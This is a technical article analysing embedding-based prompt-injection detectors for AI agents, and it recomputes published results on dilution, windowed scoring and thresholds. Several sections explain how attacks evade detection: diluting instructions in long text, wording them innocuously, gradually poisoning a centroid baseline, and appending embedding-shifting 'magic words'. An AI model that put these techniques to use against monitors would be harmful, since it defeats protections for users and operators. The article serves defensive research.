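Ayub and Majumdar also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, using three methods, and found no clear separation between malicious and harmless prompts. The plots alone are weak evidence. The two dimensions captured only 24% to 27% of the variation with principal component analysis, the only method for which the paper gives a figure, and the classes might have separated in the rest. The poor results of logistic regression are more convincing, because it used the full embeddings and still did much worse than the tree-based classifiers.

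The best combination has a reported precision and recall of about 87% each, but an AUROC of only 0.764. The precision and recall are probably averages over malicious and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each. If so, and if the AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, the classifier caught only about 56% of attacks and flagged about 4% of harmless prompts. These two assumptions are probably right, because they reproduce the reported precision of all three classifiers on OpenAI's embeddings to within 0.2 percentage points.

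### Fine-tuning the embedding model

Ayub and Majumdar did not change the embedding models. A general-purpose model may place an attack on a weather tool close to a legitimate forecast because the two have much the same topic. Developers can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples, so that the embeddings of attacks and legitimate content are further apart.

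For *MCP-Guard*, Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained E5, a multilingual embedding model, to detect attacks. They adjusted all of its weights, not just those of a classifier on top, and accuracy rose from 65.37% to 96.01%. The initial accuracy was poor, since labelling every text harmless would have scored 59% on their data. They reported the same final accuracy in the version published in July 2026. The detector is the middle stage of a larger system that can also consult a language model.

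The data consisted of 2,153 attacks and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions, and a fifth of each was used for testing. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are all consistent with the detector missing 28 of 432 attacks and flagging 14 of 621 harmless descriptions. Those counts give a recall of 93.5% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

The harmless descriptions came from a public collection of MCP tools. Xing and colleagues assembled the attacks into their own benchmark, largely from templates, text written by GPT-4, and public lists of malicious database and shell commands. They wrote some of the attacks around the metadata of real tools and removed near-duplicates. But they split the data within each type of attack, so the test contained no type missing from training. The 96% therefore applies to new examples of familiar attacks. A database command is also easy to distinguish from a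 sentence about what a tool does, so success on such cases is weak evidence that the detector would catch a planted instruction in ordinary prose.

Fine-tuning can also reduce false alarms. *injection-aware-mpnet*, a detector on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, uses an embedding model trained to separate three classes: injections, ordinary harmless text, and harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. It includes the third class because many detectors flag any text that mentions, say, a system prompt. An XGBoost classifier then scores the embeddings.

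For long documents, this detector scores overlapping windows of 256 tokens and keeps the highest score, so a planted sentence has to stand out only within its own window. However, each window adds another chance of a false alarm. A page of about 3,900 tokens makes 20 windows, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page would have an 18% chance of at least one.

### A perfect score on tool descriptions

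The best published result for tool descriptions is in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026). Three of its classifiers separated malicious from harmless descriptions without error. The paper gives enough detail to examine what the classifiers may have learned.

They collected 1,440 unique descriptions. About a third were malicious, all from MCPTox, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. To collect the harmless ones, they wrote a program that extracted tool descriptions from GitHub code in well-known repositories and from developers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian. They then read these descriptions to check that they were in English and contained no attacks.

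This was too little data for training, so they enlarged it by back-translation, translating each description into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and then back into English to get new wordings with roughly the same meaning. After they discarded results too similar to the original, the training set had grown from about 1,000 texts to nearly 4,000. They had already set aside 94 harmless and 48 malicious descriptions for testing, so no test text had a back-translated copy in the training data.

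The three classifiers used different features:

- The support vector classifier (SVC), which looks for the flat boundary that best separates two classes, used TF-IDF. This method represents a text by its words, giving more weight to those that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. It takes no account of word order or meaning.
- BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computed its own representation of each text. Mattsson and colleagues fine-tuned it together with a small classifier on top.
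- The BiLSTM, a neural network that processes a text in both directions, started from embeddings produced by a model trained on English.

All three had an F1 score of 100%. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it reaches 100% only if both do. For comparison, Cisco's published detection rules caught 10 of the 48 malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones. BERT without fine-tuning caught 2 and wrongly flagged 16.

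A detector with a perfect score on a test this small may still make errors in use. A detector with a true recall of 94% would catch all 48 attacks about one time in twenty, and one with a false-positive rate of 3% would clear all 94 harmless texts about as often.

The classifiers were less accurate when they had to choose among ten attack types and "benign". The SVC did best with an F1 score of 90.56%, followed by BERT with 88.33% and the BiLSTM with 75.62%. These averages include the 94 harmless descriptions, which all three classified correctly. The reported accuracies imply that, of the 48 attacks, the SVC named the right type for 36 (75%), BERT for 32 (67%) and the BiLSTM for 14 (29%). When Mattsson and colleagues merged the attack types with the most similar wording, BERT's F1 score rose to 97.66%.

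#### Did the classifiers learn to detect attacks or the source of the text?

In this dataset, every malicious description comes from one benchmark and every harmless one from code on GitHub. A classifier that learned only to recognise the benchmark's style would also score 100%.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 write the poisoned descriptions, showing them examples of three attack templates, and then checked and refined the results by hand. Descriptions made this way share a structure and much of their phrasing, so they are probably easy to recognise. Separating the test set before back-translation prevented one kind of leak, but descriptions from the same template could still end up in both the training and test sets.

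Several of the results fit this explanation. The SVC reached 100% from words alone, so the task did not require understanding what a description would make an agent do. The BiLSTM named the wrong type for most attacks but never classified an attack as harmless, as expected if all the attacks shared some obvious feature. Mattsson and colleagues found that, among the words that influenced BERT most, "must", "should" and "will" counted towards malicious, and "get", "about" and "details" towards harmless. Words for dangerous actions, such as "delete" and "execute", were not among the most influential.

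These results do not prove that the classifiers learned only to recognize each example's source. Attacks have to get the agent to do something, so "must" may be a real sign of an attack as well as a quirk of the benchmark's wording. But Alfred and Bob's scanner also found instructions in genuine tools, so relying on this cue risks false alarms. Mattsson and colleagues interpret the perfect scores as a sign that the models learned contextual cues, though they add that the task may be easy for such models.

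Because label and source coincide in all 1,440 texts, only new data could settle the question. Researchers could have GPT-4 rewrite genuine descriptions in the benchmark's style, without adding an attack, and count the false alarms. They could also plant attacks by other writers in the descriptions from GitHub and count the misses. The closest test in the paper is a trial on Claude's agent skills. The detector had some success, but Mattsson and colleagues concluded that it would need training data made for skills. They also acknowledge that it would struggle with attacks that differ substantially from those in MCPTox.

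Another problem with their working version is that it checks only the description of the tool the model has chosen, just before the call. Since the poisoned tool in MCPTox never runs, the check would examine the description of the legitimate tool that the attack misuses, and allow the call. Scanning every description when the client connects to a server would avoid this.

#### Attacks without the usual signs

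*Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that trained detectors can miss attacks that lack the features they have learned. It tested three widely used classifiers that work directly on text: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2. The test case was an instruction in innocuous language, hidden in an ordinary document. The classifiers scored it 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale where 1 means certainly malicious.

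The two detectors gave low scores for different reasons. Prompt-Guard-2's score depended mainly on how harmful the content sounded, so it was close to zero even when the instruction stood alone. ProtectAI-v2 scored the instruction at 0.523 on its own, but the surrounding document lowered the score to 0.070. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy, because a threshold low enough to catch attacks that score this close to zero would also flag many harmless texts.

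### Measuring drift from a clean counterpart

Another approach scores a text by its drift, the cosine distance between its embedding and that of a clean version of the same text. This comparison removes much of the variation in topic and style that makes attacks hard to separate from harmless text.

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, tested this on emails from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft dataset of attacks that members of the public wrote against an AI email assistant. Their method has four steps:

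1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each malicious email, with instructions to keep the original task and remove the attack. This produced about 86,000 pairs of an injected text and its clean version. The researchers had OpenAI's models generate another 86,000 pairs in which both texts were clean.
2. They fine-tune an embedding model on about 7% of the pairs, labelling clean–clean pairs as similar and injected–clean pairs as not similar.
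3. The fine-tuned model computes the drift of each remaining pair.
4. An algorithm fits two bell curves to all the drift scores, treats the lower one as clean and the higher one as injected, and looks for a threshold between them. It aims for a false-positive rate of at most 3% and for flagging about half of all pairs.

The detector first learns from thousands of labelled attacks. "Zero-shot" in the title means that it needs no further training after step 2.

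Sekar and colleagues summarize the results as an accuracy above 93% with a false-positive rate below 3%. The table shows the results for each of the four embedding models on 51,603 test pairs. Half of the pairs were clean, so the accuracy and recall determine the false-positive rate in the last column.

| Embedding model | Accuracy | Recall | Reported false-positive rate | Rate implied by accuracy and recall |
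|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 90.75% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The accuracy claim holds for three of the four models, and the false-positive claim holds only as an average. The reported rates don't match the other figures for any of the models. Sentence-BERT's overall recall of 81.78% is also arithmetically impossible, because its recall is at least 86.2% in every attack category. These discrepancies are too small to overturn the main finding that the two kinds of pair differ in drift.

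It is less clear that the drift measures whether a prompt contains a malicious request. The paper prints one example for each of its five attack categories, and in four of them the "clean" version still asks the assistant to send the email that the attacker wanted. GPT-3.5 had removed only the fake system markers, garbled text or claims of authority around the request. If these examples are typical, the fine-tuned models learned to detect these additions and to treat a plainly worded malicious request as clean.

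The threshold also suits the test better than it would suit real use. Half of the test pairs contained an attack, and the algorithm aimed to flag about half. An operator whose tools receive one attack in 10,000 texts would need a different target. With so few attacks, the two bell curves might describe two kinds of harmless text.

#### Where would the clean counterpart come from?

In the test, every suspicious email came with a clean version. For a tool description, the version that the user or company approved earlier can serve as the clean one. Measuring drift from that version supplements pinning with an estimate of how far the meaning has moved, which could help an operator decide which updates to review first.

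But a small drift doesn't make an update safe. Suppose the approved description of the weather tool from the earlier example lies at (1, 0, 0). Adding the umbrella advertisement moves it to (0.96, 0.28, 0), a drift of 0.04. A legitimate update that adds a long explanation of when to use the tool might move it to (0.8, 0.6, 0), a drift of 0.20. An operator who reviewed only the large changes would read the legitimate update and skip the advertisement. The method also doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the user approved it.

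Most tool outputs have no clean counterpart. Fetching the same web page again returns the same planted text. Earlier outputs from the tool can differ for harmless reasons, and the centroid detector already compares a new output with their average. An operator could have a language model write a clean version of every output, as GPT-3.5 did for the emails, but this adds a model call each time and exposes the rewriting model to the planted instruction. If the rewrite were reliably clean, the agent could read it instead of the original, and there would be little need to measure the drift.

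## Why can an injected instruction look normal to an embedding?

Every detector described so far relies on planted text moving an embedding away from normal text or towards known attacks. An attack can escape detection even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. The instruction may be such a small part of a long output that the embedding hardly changes. It may also be on the same topic as the harmless text, and an embedding mainly represents a text's topic.

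### Dilution in long outputs

An embedding has the same number of entries whether the text is one line or ten pages long. Many embedding models compute a vector for every token and average them, so each sentence has less influence as the text grows. Researchers call this dilution. A simplified model treats the embedding of a long output as the average of its parts' embeddings, weighted by length. If $b$ is the unit vector of the harmless part, $a$ that of the planted part, and $p$ the planted share of the text, the embedding is

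$$x = (1-p)\,b + p\,a$$

If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, the cosine distance between the poisoned output and the clean one is

$$d = 1 - \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{(1-p)^2 + p^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between the poisoned output and the planted text on its own has the same denominator, with $p$ on top.

| Planted share of the text | Distance from the clean output | Similarity to the planted text alone |
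|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 54% | 0.35 | 0.76 |

A centroid detector with Zeph's default threshold of 0.35 would therefore miss the attack until planted text made up more than half of the output. When the planted share is small, the distance is about half the square of the share, so halving the share cuts the distance to roughly a quarter. Similarity to the planted text falls only in proportion to the share, so a detector that compares outputs with stored attacks loses its signal more slowly. But at a 5% share, even an exact copy of a stored attack gives a similarity of only 0.05, which a harmless text can easily exceed.

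If a clean page lies 0.200 from the tool's centroid, adding 5% of planted text whose embedding is at right angles to both moves the page to 0.201. Lowering the threshold would not help catch this, because clean outputs differ from one another by far more than 0.001.

The embeddings of real texts are rarely at right angles, which makes detection harder still. If the cosine between the planted and harmless parts is 0.3, the planted share has to reach 66% before the distance crosses 0.35. If the cosine is above 0.65, the detector would accept the instruction even on its own. The cosine depends heavily on the embedding model. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average distance between sentences from the same corpus was about 0.8 with all-mpnet, 0.6 with bge-large and 0.2 with e5-large. With e5-large, a planted sentence no more unusual than the average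 one would be well within a threshold of 0.35.

For pages that cover many subjects, the simplified model instead underestimates the effect of a planted sentence. It treats the harmless part as pointing in a single direction, but the harmless sentences on such a page partly cancel out, which gives the planted sentence more influence. If the average of the harmless sentences has length 0.5, a 5% share moves the page by 0.005 instead of 0.001. However, a tool that returns such pages also has more varied outputs, so it needs a higher threshold.

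### How real embeddings behave

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents ranging from Reddit posts to medical publications and compared the embeddings before and after. The table shows distances, converted from their average similarities, for insertions that made up 20% of the text. The averaging model predicts a distance of 0.030 wherever the insertion is. The three groups of embedding models differ in how they represent word order.

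| Group of embedding models | Text inserted at the start | Text inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| Rotary positions (RoPE) | 0.181 | 0.032 |
| Distance-based attention (ALiBi) | 0.019 | 0.001 |

For insertions at the end, the averaging model is about right for two groups and overestimates the change for the third. The same text at the start moves the embedding at least three times as far. Part of that gap may arise because Lee and colleagues cut the end off documents that exceeded an embedding model's length limit, which could have removed some of the text inserted there.

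They also approximated each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. The best weights accounted for 87.6% of the variation on average. This supports the idea of averaging, although fitting the weights to each document inflates the figure somewhat. Earlier sentences tended to get larger weights, even after the researchers shuffled the sentences.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, found a similar bias in two models that accept up to 8,192 tokens. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles in every order. The embedding represented the first article best and usually represented the second and third worst. So a comment planted below a long article may move the embedding even less than its length suggests. The researchers reduced the bias in one of the models by spreading its attention evenly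 over the text.

None of these tests involved attacks. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in papers, résumés, code reviews and email threads that ran to thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. A detector based on embedding vectors flagged nothing in either synthetic or real documents, so it missed every attack and raised no false alarms. Dilution is a likely explanation, but a badly placed threshold would give the same result.

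### Scoring a text in pieces

The usual remedy is to split the output into pieces, score each one and keep the highest score, as *injection-aware-mpnet* does. A 50-token instruction is 1% of a 5,000-token page but half of a 100-token piece, for which the averaging model gives a distance of 0.29.

The price is more false alarms. If each of $N$ pieces has a probability $q$ of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the probability of flagging a harmless document is

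$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

With $q$ at 1%, the 18% chance of a false alarm for 20 pieces rises to 63% for 100.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) measured this with a detector for one type of attack, instructions that take effect only when a later condition is met. The detector embeds overlapping 15-word windows, each starting five words after the previous one, and a linear classifier scores each window. The table shows how often it flagged harmless emails of different lengths at a fixed threshold. The "predicted" column applies the formula above, with $q$ set to 3.3% to match the shortest emails.

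| Words | Windows | False-positive rate, measured | False-positive rate, predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% | 0.9999 |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% | 0.9996 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% | 0.9978 |

The measured rate rises more slowly than predicted, probably because neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words and tend to produce the same errors, but the detector still flagged every harmless text of 2,000 words. The AUROC hardly fell, because it compares poisoned and harmless texts of the same length, and the poisoned ones still scored higher. With a suitable threshold, the detector would have caught 96.8% of the attacks in 2,000-word texts without flagging any of the 500 harmless ones. These figures are for familiar attacks; on phrases it had not seen in training, the detector caught 88.0%, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%.

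The threshold therefore has to rise with length. Solving the formula for $q$ gives the error rate to aim for in each piece, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate for the whole document:

$$q = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

For 398 windows and an $\alpha$ of 1%, $q$ is about 1 in 40,000. An operator would need a lot of clean text to measure such a rare error. It is easier to collect harmless documents of similar length, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold from those scores. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) used a trained detector that scores web pages in overlapping 512-token windows, and set thresholds on the whole-page scores. Its false-positive rates were between 0.8% and 1.2%. If half of the test pages contained attacks, its F1 scores imply a recall of about 97% on raw HTML and 83.5% on two simpler versions of the pages. The detector is a fine-tuned language model, so this shows that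 scoring in windows can work, but not that a similarity score would do as well.

A threshold set on one kind of document can fail on another because the lengths differ. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* set a threshold on emails with a median length of 200 words, aiming for 5% false positives. At that threshold, the detector flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of government reports, whose median length was 6,690 words. In a separate test on 100-word excerpts, with a threshold set for that length, the false positive rate was between 3.6% and 8.5% for every source. A tool whose outputs range from one line to a whole page would need several thresholds.

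Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven released detectors on 683 commercial contracts. They counted a contract as flagged if any piece of it scored above 0.5. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 92%, and the detector at 0% was no better than chance at telling a poisoned contract from its clean version. Liu and colleagues tried several piece lengths with existing detectors. Shorter pieces reduced misses but produced many more false positives, and no length gave a good balance.

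### Piece length and split instructions

For a centroid detector, pieces have to be very short. The averaging model gives these distances for a 30-token instruction:

| Length of the piece | Planted share | Distance from the clean piece |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 6% | 0.002 |
| 128 tokens | 23% | 0.04 |
| 60 tokens | 50% | 0.29 |
| 55 tokens | 55% | 0.36 |

Many detectors can process at most 512 tokens at once, so windows of that size are common. They suit a classifier that has learned to react to a few words, but they would barely help a detector that measures distance from an average.

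Scoring short pieces can also cause false alarms. A long page averages out the differences between its sentences, but a single sentence can be far from that average. Gao and colleagues derive a formula for the sentences of one text that matches the earlier one for the outputs of a server with several tools. For ten sentences that are on average 0.6 apart, the figure for bge-large, the formula gives an average distance of 0.32 between each sentence and the whole text. A threshold of 0.35 that works for whole pages would therefore flag many ordinary sentences. An operator who scores pieces has to build the reference set from pieces of the same length, and even then harmless pieces may be too varied for one centroid.

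Trained classifiers can also behave differently on short texts. Heimann and colleagues tested detectors on harmless contract excerpts of increasing length. One detector's false alarm rate fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens, so splitting text into shorter pieces to find small instructions would have caused many more false alarms.

Cutting a text into pieces can split an instruction between two of them. If the border between two 60-token pieces falls in the middle of a 30-token instruction, each piece contains 15 planted tokens, and the distance drops from 0.29 to 0.05. Overlapping pieces prevent this. If a new 60-token piece starts every 30 tokens, at least one contains the whole instruction, but there are about twice as many pieces to score and more chances of a false alarm. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, any phrase of up to 11 words fits entirely within at least one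 of the 15-word windows.

Scoring a text in pieces works only if one piece contains enough of the instruction to look unusual by itself. Overlapping the pieces cannot help when parts of the instruction are in different paragraphs or in the outputs of different calls.

Some detectors score only the beginning of a long text. In the tests in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ten of 14 released detectors received long inputs only up to a limit of 512 to 2,048 tokens, so anything after that had no effect on the score. Embedding models have length limits too, so an operator should check what happens to text beyond them.

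### Topic and authority

An injected instruction may look harmless even when it is embedded separately from the surrounding text, because whether it is an injection depends on who wrote it. Suppose a user tells an agent to read a shared inbox and follow any payment requests from the finance manager, and one email asks for payment of an attached invoice. The agent should pay if the manager wrote the email, but the same words from a stranger are an indirect prompt injection. Both versions have the same embedding and therefore the same score, so no detector that receives only the text can tell them apart, whatever its threshold or reference set. It would need information about the source, such as a verified sender.

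An injected instruction is easier to detect when a tool's normal outputs never contain instructions. A request to make a payment is out of place in a weather tool's output, and a detector with a reference set for that tool may find it. Emails, support tickets and project documents are full of genuine requests, so an attacker's polite request about the same subject can have an embedding close to theirs. A news article that quotes an attack can cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because its embedding may be close to those of known attacks even though the article only reports the instruction.

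Embedding models learn mostly from pairs of texts that match in subject or literal meaning, such as questions with relevant passages, or paraphrases. In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this training neglects what a speaker implies or intends. They tested embeddings on seven datasets about implied meaning, attitudes and social bias. A simple method based on which words occur in the text averaged 62.2% accuracy. Sentence-BERT, a widely used small model, reached 64.8%, and the best embedding built from a large language model reached 75.2%. So embeddings capture some meaning beyond the topic, and larger models capture more. None of the datasets tested whether a text had the authority to give an instruction, so the results are only indirect evidence about injections.

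Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 short sentences addressed to a contract reviewer, varying the request and the wording independently. Some sentences asked for something harmful, such as leaving a finding out of the report, and others made a harmless request. Ten of the eleven detectors flagged harmful requests at a rate at most 14 percentage points above the rate for harmless ones, and some of the ten flagged harmful requests less often. For the eleventh, the difference was 28 points. By contrast, adding one stock phrase typical of injections raised the average score by at least 0.46 in all eight detectors whose scores had room to rise.

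They also separated dilution from a failure to recognise the instruction at all. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four instructions written like ordinary prompts when it received them alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three, because the surrounding text hid the signal. The five instructions written in contract language usually went unflagged even when alone. None of the seven detectors that left most clean contracts unflagged caught more than two of them, so splitting the contract into smaller pieces would not have helped much.

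Detectors miss differences that a more capable model can find in the same sentences. When prompted to consider what an instruction targeted and what effect it would have, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged harmful requests 98 percentage points more often than harmless ones. This does not solve the invoice case, where the words are identical.

### A test with harmlessly worded instructions

*Confidently Wrong* found the low scores for innocuously worded instructions in a test that varied wording and context separately. The innocuous instructions changed the model's task, for example by making it answer in another language. A second group of instructions sounded harmful. Each detector scored both kinds alone and inside ordinary documents. The table gives the average scores, where 1 means certainly malicious.

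| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The paper's explanation is that the detectors react to harmful content, not to an instruction that doesn't belong. This fits the larger Prompt-Guard-2 well. It fits the smaller one less well, because that model gave the two wordings almost the same score when each was tested alone. ProtectAI-v2 also fits poorly, because it gave the harmful wording the lower score.

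A further test surrounded the instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding to find out why ProtectAI-v2's score fell inside a document. At the full length, the average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Dilution alone should have lowered the score about as much in both cases. Coherent, harmless text made the instruction look harmless, so this classifier does more than average the parts of its input.

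Lowering the thresholds would not help much, because clean documents often scored just as high. In a larger set of attacks that changed the model's task, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, meaning it ranked attacks below clean documents more often than above them. The larger and smaller Prompt-Guard-2 models had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.59. With thresholds set for 1% false positives on ordinary prompts, the three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these attacks. ProtectAI-v2 also flagged 40% of the clean documents and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

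The documents all came from one benchmark, and no tested input was longer than 206 tokens. In the larger test, the instruction was always at the end. The results therefore provide little evidence about long web pages or instructions in other positions.

### How far the finding applies to similarity scores

ProtectAI-v2 and Prompt-Guard-2 are text classifiers fine-tuned on labelled attacks. They do not compare embeddings with a reference set, so the scores in the table can't be converted into cosine distances. A centroid detector would measure how closely an instruction resembled the tool's usual output, not whether it sounded harmful. It might flag a harmlessly worded instruction because the tool never returns anything like it. If the tool does return similar requests, the detector would have no basis for flagging the instruction.

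A detector that compares text with stored attacks probably has the same weakness. If the stored attacks mostly sound harmful, an injected instruction that sounds innocuous will probably be closer to the detector's harmless examples. Classifiers fine-tuned to detect injections still missed most of these attacks, so a general-purpose embedding model without that training is unlikely to do better. This is an inference, because the study did not test similarity scores on the same attacks.

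The paper tested one embedding-based detector, a decision-tree classifier trained on the embeddings of ordinary prompts and direct attacks. On documents, its false-positive rate was close to 100% and its AUROC was about 0.62. It had learned to flag unfamiliar kinds of text rather than injections, and the author dropped it from the main comparison. In another check, a classifier using sentence embeddings identified which type of attack dataset a text came from with an AUROC of 0.99 or more. The embeddings contained plenty of information about the kind of text, but the first classifier could not reliably use them to tell which documents contained an attack.

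## What happens when an attacker adapts to the detector?

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works or can query it, and adjusts the attack to get past it. Even without this knowledge or access, an attacker can hide an attack by diluting it with benign text or keeping it close to the topic of the legitimate content. An adaptive attacker can also change what the detector treats as normal, move a text's embedding without changing its meaning, or use the detector's outputs to improve the next attempt.

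### Shifting the baseline

A centroid detector relies on a clean reference set, but Zeph's guard forms its first centroid from a server's first ten outputs, and a dishonest server writes all of them. If an attacker can only plant text in pages that an honest server fetches, five planted pages among the first ten are enough to make the guard accept more pages like them at its default threshold of 0.35. This assumes that the planted pages' embeddings are at right angles to those of ordinary pages.

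After the first ten, each new output has a fixed weight of 1%. A unit test in Zeph checks how well this limits drift. It records ten outputs at (1, 0), followed by 50 attack outputs at (0, 1). After $m$ attack outputs, the centroid is

$$c_m = (0.99^m,\; 1-0.99^m)$$

and the next attack output lies at the distance

$$d_m = 1 - \frac{1-0.99^m}{\sqrt{0.99^{2m} + (1-0.99^m)^2}}$$

After 50 attack outputs, the centroid is (0.605, 0.395) and the distance is 0.45, so the guard would still flag the next one. After 62, the same number as for a legitimate change of format, the distance falls just below 0.35 and the guard accepts the new outputs. The unit test would not catch this because it only checks that the centroid's first number is above 0.5, which remains true up to the 68th attack output. According to a comment in the test, the cap only limits the rate of drift, and 1,000 attack outputs would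 move the centroid all the way.

The table shows how many attack outputs are needed before the guard accepts the next one, with the cap and with an ordinary average that weights every recorded output equally.

| Clean outputs recorded first | Ordinary average | Zeph's fixed weight of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 62 |
| 100 | 86 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 856 | 62 |

The cap protects a new centroid but makes an old one easier to move, because a long clean history no longer counts for more.

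*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves a more general version of this result, motivated by the detection of malicious web traffic. It uses straight-line distance and calls the detector's threshold the radius. To move the centroid by $D$ radii, an attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ outputs if the detector keeps every output, where $n$ is the number it started with. If the detector keeps a fixed number of outputs, $n$, the attacker needs only $nD$. Zeph's weight of 1% corresponds to keeping 100 outputs. Keeping every output is safer, but the centroid then hardly adapts when a tool legitimately changes.

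They also tested a seemingly safer rule, in which each new output replaces the most similar stored one to keep the stored set varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, an attacker could still move the centroid at a steady rate. With many dimensions, the centroid moved even faster than under the simple fixed-weight rule. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so this rule is probably a poor choice for them.

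#### Admitting only unflagged outputs

The unit test adds every attack output to the centroid, even those the guard would have flagged. If the guard added only unflagged outputs, it would reject all 50. The attacker would have to start with outputs just inside the threshold and move further only as the centroid moved. With perfect control over the embeddings, this would take 83 outputs instead of 62.

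The practical benefit is larger than those numbers suggest. Small changes in wording can move an embedding unpredictably, so it is hard to write a series of texts that lie exactly where the attacker needs them. Honest outputs also arrive in between and pull the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov calculated the effect of these honest outputs. If a share $\nu$ of the outputs comes from the attacker, the average displacement can't exceed

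$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, however long the attack lasts. With a share of 10%, the limit is 0.11 radii. An attack text that lies two radii from the centroid needs a displacement of one radius, so the attacker would have to supply half of all outputs. The theorem assumes that the detector admits every honest output. It is good news for an honest server that occasionally fetches a malicious page, but it doesn't limit a dishonest server, which controls everything it returns.

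Another safeguard they analysed is to stop updating the centroid when false alarms increase, because as the centroid moves towards an attack, it moves away from normal outputs. With Zeph's threshold, the warning could come too late. In the two-dimensional example, the guard accepts the attack after 62 attack outputs but doesn't flag a normal output until after 78. Any threshold above 0.29 lets one centroid accept two kinds of text whose embeddings are at right angles, as with the two-tool server. At a threshold of 0.25, normal outputs would trigger false alarms before the attack got through.

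#### Frozen and reviewed baselines

An attacker cannot move a frozen centroid, but every lasting change in a tool's normal output causes false alarms until someone rebuilds the reference set. Freezing also preserves any attack already in the reference set.

A reviewed baseline is a compromise. The detector keeps using the frozen centroid while it computes an updated one in the background, and a person checks the new examples before the update takes effect. The distance between the two centroids can show when a review is due. In the example, the updated centroid has moved 0.24 from the original by the time the guard would accept the attack. An alert set at 0.10 would go off after 40 attack outputs. It would also go off after a legitimate change of format, but the reviewer could approve the change.

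### Moving the embedding without changing the meaning

Detectors also assume that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings and that texts with different meanings do not. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit a regularity in the embeddings that has little to do with meaning.

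In many models, the embeddings of all texts lean in the same direction. Each embedding can be written as $e = \mu + \tilde e$, where $\mu$ is the average over a large collection of texts and $\tilde e$ is the part specific to one text. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine similarity between unrelated texts is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured $\lVert\mu\rVert$ for 38 models, most of them chosen because the value was high. It ranged from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.86 for e5-small, which means average similarities of 0.04 and 0.74.

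Liang and colleagues found short additions that push almost any text further in this common direction. On the embedding model sentence-t5-base, the average similarity between unrelated texts is 0.71. Attaching the same addition to one text of each pair raised it to 0.79. Other additions lowered the similarity between texts that mean the same thing. The similarity between an encyclopedia entry and its simplified version fell from 0.96 to 0.89 on sentence-t5-base, and from 0.97 to 0.34 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model used to produce embeddings.

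In a centroid detector, the first kind of addition could bring a planted instruction closer to the centroid, because the centroid also points partly in the common direction. The second kind could move an attack away from its copy in a reference set. For trained classifiers, the problem is that the addition moves the text to a region where they had few or no training examples.

Liang and colleagues tested the additions on classifiers that used embeddings to identify harmful chatbot prompts and answers. The table shows AUROC ranges across three kinds of classifier, each tested on both prompts and answers. The last column uses the most damaging addition for each combination.

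| Embedding model | AUROC without an addition | AUROC with the most damaging addition |
|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.78–0.88 | 0.16–0.62 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.95–0.97 | 0.67–0.78 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.94–0.97 | 0.63–0.73 |

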